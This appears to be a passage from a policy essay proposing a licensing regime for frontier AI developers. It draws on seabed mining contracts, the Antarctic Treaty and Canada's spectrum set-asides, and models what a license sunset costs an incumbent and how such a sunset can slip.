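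The contracts lasted 15 years, but the time limit was weak. The Authority must grant extensions of up to five years at a time if a contractor has tried in good faith but was delayed by causes outside its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The International Seabed Authority (2026) has just approved a third extension of the contract Interoceanmetal signed in March 2001, bringing it to 30 years. A Japanese pioneer also received extensions to 2021 and 2026. Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations* reports that the council extended six exploration contracts at a single session.

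The seabed shows that a regulator can admit newcomers alongside incumbents when there is room for both. The International Seabed Authority's *Exploration Contracts* lists 15 contractors besides the original seven, with private companies arriving from 2010. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Authority has issued no contract for actual mining, because it has not finished the rules, so the seabed doesn't show whether the newcomers could have competed with the pioneers commercially.

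The reserved areas brought in developing countries, at least formally. In 2011 Nauru Ocean Resources, sponsored by the island state of Nauru, received areas originally from German, Russian and Interoceanmetal applications (International Seabed Authority, 2019). But the company is a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Unbias the News' *Back door privatization* reports that The Metals Company and its Dutch partner control half of the eight contracts in reserved areas.

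The Metals Company has also gone outside the Authority, applying through its American subsidiary for US permits to explore and mine many of the same areas under a 1980 US law whose legality under international law is disputed. In July 2026 the Authority nevertheless extended the Nauru company's contract for five years because it had met the renewal criteria, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Metals Company expects an American decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). A company that entered through a reserve may thus be no more loyal to the regime than an incumbent.

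### Earning a vote in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 also gives some countries a place automatically and requires others to earn one, though the place comes with a vote rather than a license. The 12 countries that negotiated the treaty had been active in Antarctica during an international research program in 1957–58. They have a permanent vote in the meetings that govern the continent, whether or not they continue to do research there. The 46 countries that have joined since get a vote only "during such times as" they demonstrate their interest through substantial scientific research, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition.

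Seventeen later members of the Antarctic Treaty have earned a vote, which makes it much more open than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But all existing voting members must accept each new one. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, calls this a de facto veto and describes its effect at the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, which turned down requests for a vote from Belarus, Canada and Türkiye.

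Canada applied in 2021. Russia and China questioned whether its research was substantial, and its application became tied to that of Belarus, Russia's ally. Ukraine, one of the 29 voters, opposed Belarus. After the 2024 meeting, the director of Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center said, "Of course, we have blocked this decision", citing Belarus's support for the Russian invasion. The objections to Canada had some basis, as parties had also complained in 2024 that it reported few scientific and operational activities, according to Shibata (2024). But the same governments make both the scientific and the political judgments, so nobody can separate the two.

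Every successful applicant also gains a veto, so admission may get harder over time. If each voter had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a given applicant, the applicant would have a 78% chance of admission with 12 voters but only 56% with 29. These figures are only illustrative, because in practice voters object in blocs. An AI treaty could let states earn a place without gaining a veto over later applicants. An independent body would decide whether a state had met the test, and members could overturn its decision only by a large majority.

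### Reserved licenses in Canada

An entrant reserve guarantees newcomers a share without requiring incumbents' approval. Canada tried a large one in 2008, when three national companies, Rogers, Bell and Telus, dominated mobile phone service. The government set aside 40 of the 105 megahertz in its auction of radio frequencies for new entrants, hoping for more competition and lower prices. Unlike the airport rule, which limits new entrants to a few slots, the Canadian reserve let them build whole networks.

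Before the auction, Crandall and Ingraham predicted in *The Adverse Economic Effects of Spectrum Set-Asides* that the reserve would probably attract companies that could not survive. Among the companies that entered, Globalive started Wind Mobile, Data & Audio-Visual Enterprises started Mobilicity, and the cable company Videotron built a network in Quebec. But GSMA Intelligence observed that none of the winners could automatically compete nationally.

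The prediction was partly right. In 2013 Telus bought Public Mobile, another winner in the 2008 auction, and in 2015 Rogers bought Mobilicity. Shaw, a western cable company, spent C$190 million on licenses, never launched a network with them and sold the frequencies to Rogers after a five-year ban on such sales ended. Wind survived longer. Shaw bought it in 2016, and when Rogers took over Shaw in 2023, Videotron bought Wind so that it would stay independent of the three incumbents.

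Videotron became the lasting challenger, but it was already a large company in Quebec. The reserve counted every bidder except the three biggest as an entrant, and later reserves kept helping Videotron. Goldberg calculates in *Is Canada's approach to spectrum policy driving up the costs* that reserved frequencies in a 2021 auction sold for 71% less than the incumbents paid, and that Videotron would have paid C$2.05 billion more at the incumbents' prices. An AI reserve that defined entrants as broadly could go to any rich technology company that had not yet built a frontier model. That would suit a policy meant to create more strong rivals, but not one meant to help start-ups.

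Prices did fall where entrants became established. Canada's Competition Bureau reported in 2019 that the three incumbents charged 35% to 40% less in areas where smaller rivals had more than about 5.5% of the market. The comparison is imperfect because entrants chose cities, where networks cost less to run per customer, but the difference is large. The reserve also had costs for bidders. In *Regulatory Policy Goals and Spectrum Auction Design*, a report written for Telus, Dippon found that the 2008 auction raised 138% more than the average prediction, and he mainly blamed arbitrage opportunities created by the reserve. Telus was not a neutral client, but Shaw's purchase and resale look much like the arbitrage he described.

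Regulators also need to repeat a reserve. In 2015 Canada set aside 30 of 50 megahertz, and Wind, Videotron and the smaller operator Bragg won 11 of the 14 reserved licenses. Mobilicity won none, according to RCR Wireless News' *Canada AWS-3 spectrum auction lasts 1 day, generates $1.67B in total bids*. Wind bought its share at the minimum price, and Connectivity Business thought the new spectrum would let it offer faster service. If Canada had stopped after its 2008 reserve, the surviving entrants would have had trouble keeping up with new technology.

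### What a sunset costs an incumbent

A reserve limits how many licenses incumbents receive, and a sunset limits how long they keep them. Suppose a license earns rent at the end of each year, rent grows at a yearly rate g, and the holder discounts future money at a rate r, with g lower than r. A license that lasts T years is then worth this share of a permanent one:

1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^T

Take a ten-year license, a first-year rent of $1 billion and a discount rate of 10%.

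| Yearly rent | Permanent license | Ten-year license | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $10 billion | $6.1 billion | 61% |
| Grows 8% a year | $50 billion | $8.4 billion | 17% |
| Grows 8% a year, with a 10% chance each year after the first that it ends for good | $7.8 billion | $5.5 billion | 71% |

In a mature industry with constant rent, a ten-year license is a cheap way to buy the incumbent's consent, because the incumbent keeps most of the value and the government gets the license back at the end. If rent grows 8% a year, the license is worth more in dollars, but the incumbent gives up about $42 billion instead of $4 billion. It would need a term of about 52 years to keep 61% of the value.

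This matters most when the outside option grows along with the industry. Suppose an actor could get half the value of a permanent license by staying outside. It would accept a ten-year license if rent were constant but refuse one if rent grew 8% a year. So a ten-year license is a weak inducement in a fast-growing industry, at least for an actor with a good outside option.

Rapid turnover, by contrast, makes a ten-year license worth more relative to a permanent one, because an incumbent that fears falling behind discounts the distant future heavily. In the third row of the table, a 10% yearly chance of losing the rent for good makes the ten-year license worth 71% of a permanent one, despite the same growth. The leading company in AI changes often, so some incumbents might accept a sunset that a secure leader would refuse. But if licenses shut out the followers, the leaders have less reason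 to fear being overtaken.

### A sample rule

No lawmaker has proposed the following rule for AI. It combines the parts of these precedents that worked, and its numbers are only examples.

1. The regulator issues at most eight licenses, and nobody may control more than one.
2. An incumbent is a company that had trained a frontier model, released or not, by the day lawmakers published the bill. It receives a provisional license to keep offering its existing models, but every new frontier model must pass the safety test before release.
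3. Each incumbent submits its models within three months to the same test that entrants face. Its provisional license ends after twelve months. If the regulator is late, it may extend that period once, by six months.
4. Up to five incumbents that pass receive full licenses. If more pass, the five with the highest scores receive them.
5. The regulator reserves three licenses for the entrants that pass with the highest scores. If fewer than three pass, the unused places stay open to entrants.
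6. Two licenses expire at the end of each year from the third to the sixth, starting with those of the lowest-scoring incumbents and finishing with those of the entrants. Any company that passes the test may compete for them, without any renewal expectancy for the holder. Later licenses last four years.
7. Holders cannot sell their licenses, and only a new law can extend one.

The order of expiry rewards incumbents for doing well in the test, and it gives the longest first terms to entrants, which may still have to build a customer base. By the end of the fifth year, no company still holds a license just for being early. Under a treaty, states would take the place of companies, and each state could choose its own developers.

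### Hard cases

Suppose senior researchers leave an incumbent after the cutoff date and start their own company. They may have built the model that earned their old employer its automatic license, but their company is an entrant and can apply for a reserved license. If all three are taken, it has to wait for the next licenses to expire. Staggering shortens the wait, because two licenses become available every year instead of all eight every four years. The bigger risk is that an incumbent sets up a sham company to win a second license. The seabed rules barred any member of a registered consortium from registering separately, and the limit on control would do the same here.

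When two holders merge, the merged company keeps one license and the other becomes available at the next award. This is meant to prevent what happened with American airlines, where the protected carriers merged with one another and nobody replaced them. An incumbent that buys a company with a reserved license would also have to give up one of the two licenses, so it could not do what Rogers did with Mobilicity. One drawback is that investors would pay less for start-ups, because large rivals would have less reason to buy them. The regulator would also have to watch for deals in which an incumbent hires most of a start-up's staff without buying the company.

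A bankrupt holder is a harder case, because its creditors will regard the license as its most valuable asset. Under the sample rule, they could sell its chips and code but not its license. The models would still need guarding while the company closed, so the law should require each holder to set aside money for several months of security. An appointed manager could keep essential services running until customers had moved. Awarding the next license might take a year, and customers would have one fewer supplier until then.

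A fast follower that trains a model close to the frontier after the cutoff date and publishes its weights can apply for a reserved license like any other entrant. Because nobody can recall published weights, the test should also cover what others could do by retraining the model. If the company is abroad and outside the law, its model may still reach domestic users. The regulator would then have to consider whether its cap still achieved anything for models at that level, or only raised prices for licensed ones.

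If a state let its frontier program lapse and its old model had fallen behind before the cutoff, a treaty version of the sample rule would not treat the state as an incumbent, though it could apply as an entrant once it resumed work. If the program lapsed after the state had received a license, it would be better to let the state keep its place until the license expired, provided inspectors could confirm that the program was dormant, and then make it compete again. Suspending the license until work resumed, as the Antarctic rule for later members suggests, would encourage a state to keep a dangerous program running just to protect its position. The original Antarctic parties can keep their votes even if their research stops. That does little harm with votes, but a similar rule for AI could leave one of eight licenses unused for decades.

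### Who would reject the rule

The strongest incumbent would probably object most. Its automatic right lasts at most five years, which is worth 38% of a permanent license if rent is constant and 9% if rent grows 8% a year. It might win again afterward, but a company that expects to lead for a long time would prefer no licensing at all. Incumbents unsure of passing the test would also object, although one that expected to come fifth might like a guaranteed place for three years.

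Entrants could reasonably complain that five of the eight places go to incumbents first. An entrant might score higher than the fifth incumbent and still lose to a better entrant, so the rule gives up some safety in return for consent. Safety advocates may dislike the provisional year because it also gives up some safety. Critics of any approval system, such as David Sacks, would dislike the whole design.

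Neither the United States nor China would accept losing its place in a competition, so treaty negotiators might have to give both countries lasting places and apply the expiry rule only to companies in those countries. That would create a permanent class of states, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, although reserving some places for other states would leave it partly open.

### How a sunset slips

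An incumbent that accepts a sunset can still lobby to remove it. In the example with 8% growth, a ten-year license is worth $8.4 billion at the start. When it expires, another ten years are worth about $18 billion, because the yearly rent has more than doubled. The holder has more to gain from lobbying at the end than it had at the beginning, and more money to spend on it. If the rent stays constant, the extension is worth $6.1 billion, the same as the original license.

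If a company thinks there is an even chance that lobbying will make its ten-year license permanent, that license is worth about 58% as much to it as a permanent one, instead of 17%. An incumbent may therefore accept a sunset partly because it does not expect the sunset to take effect.

The seabed contracts show how a sunset date can be postponed with little opposition. The agreement made extension the normal outcome whenever mining was not yet profitable, and mining has not been profitable for any contractor. The AI equivalent would be a clause extending licenses while the regulator was still developing its re-award procedure. License holders could then delay the procedure with lawsuits and requests for more consultation.

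Several parts of the sample rule make this harder. The law sets out the re-award procedure from the start, and licenses lapse unless their holders win them again. Entrants already inside the system, or waiting for the next award, have a reason to oppose an extension. Because expiry dates are staggered, only two holders face expiry in any year, and the others may welcome a strong rival's loss. But all of them will face expiry eventually, so they share an interest in a precedent for renewal. A legislature can also change its own law whenever enough members want to, and the best time for holders to ask for an extension would be just before the first two licenses expire.
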